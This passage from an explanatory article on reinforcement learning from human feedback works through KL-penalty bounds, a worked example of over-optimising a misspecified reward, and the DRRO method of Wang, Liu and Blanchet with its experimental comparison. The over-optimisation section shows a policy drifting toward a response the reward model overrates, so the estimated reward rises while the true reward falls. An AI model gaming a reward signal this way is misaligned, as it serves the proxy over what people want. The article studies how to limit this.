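| 1.2 | 0.198 | 0.068 | 0.110 |

With the noisiest reward, unpenalised training produces a worse policy than the reference policy, while penalised training still improves on it. The penalty works here because the reference policy is good. If the reference policy instead gave the worse response 90% of the time, the penalised policy would still give it 75% of the time, even with an exact reward.

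Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an inequality that makes this protection precise. Let h(y) be the absolute error of the reward model on response y. For any policy π and any number η > 0,

E_π[h] ≤ (1/η) × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref(e^(ηh))].

The last term depends only on the reference policy, so a policy's average reward error can be large only if errors are already large under the reference policy or the policy moves far from it. Suppose the reward model is exact except for one response, which it overrates by 4 and which the reference policy gives one time in a thousand. With η = 1.25, the inequality limits the average error to 0.51 for any policy within a KL divergence of 0.5 from the reference. A policy would need a divergence of about 2.8 to give the overrated response half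 the time.

The inequality does not distinguish noise from misspecification. The difference matters as more labels arrive, because a developer can safely relax the penalty as noise shrinks, but more labels do not remove misspecification.

### Over-optimising a misspecified reward

Add two more responses to the last example. The reference policy gives an ordinary response, worth 0, half the time and a good one, worth 1, almost as often. The reward model scores both correctly. The rare response is worth −1, but the reward model gives it 3. The best penalised policy then changes with τ as follows:

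| τ | Share of the overrated response | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 22% | 1.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.19 | −0.22 |

At first, training mostly shifts probability from the ordinary response to the good one, and the true reward rises. Later, it mostly shifts probability to the overrated response, and the true reward falls while the estimated reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

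There is no noise in this example. If the reward model can't distinguish the overrated response from responses that people like, more labels of the same kind will leave its score at 3. A variance reduction method only makes the estimates scatter less around that score, and the remaining loss is the misspecification term R(θ̄) in Ye and colleagues' regret theorem.

Wang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward it was trained on kept rising, but its quality, measured by a stronger reward model used as a stand-in for the truth, first improved and then declined.

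Their own method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), allows for errors in the reward model. For each prompt, it considers every set of rewards whose absolute differences from the estimates add up to at most δ. Ordinary distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. DRRO instead minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy for the same set of rewards.

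If two responses have estimated rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, both methods always give the first response when δ is below 0.8. Just above 0.8, DRO jumps to giving each response half the time, because that limits the damage from an error in either reward. DRRO shifts gradually, giving the first response with probability ½ + 0.4/δ, which is 90% at δ = 1 and 70% at δ = 2. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, DRRO's true reward is at least as high as DRO's.

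That condition fails when the reward model ranks a bad response first. In the three-response example with δ = 6, DRRO gives the overrated response 61% of the time and has a true reward of −0.33. DRO gives each response a third of the time and has a true reward of 0.

For language models, Wang and colleagues turn DRRO into a bonus added to the rewards in GRPO, and let δ grow as the policy moves away from the reference. They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on one reward model and measured its quality with another, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of pairs. Both columns show the improvement over the starting policy at the point where the second model's score was highest:

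| Method | Score from the evaluating model | Score from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Several reward models, minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Averaging several reward models reduces variance, yet it did worse than PPO or GRPO with a single reward model. This can happen because averaging removes the differences between the models but keeps any mistake they share. This was only one experiment with a small policy, however, and the evaluating model also makes errors.

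Wang and colleagues also used the evaluating model to set DRRO's initial δ and tune other settings, and a developer may not have such a model. They note that every method can deteriorate once the policy has moved too far, so reaching the scores in the table requires stopping at the right moment. The training reward keeps rising after that moment, so to know when to stop, the developer needs fresh human judgments or another measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's errors.
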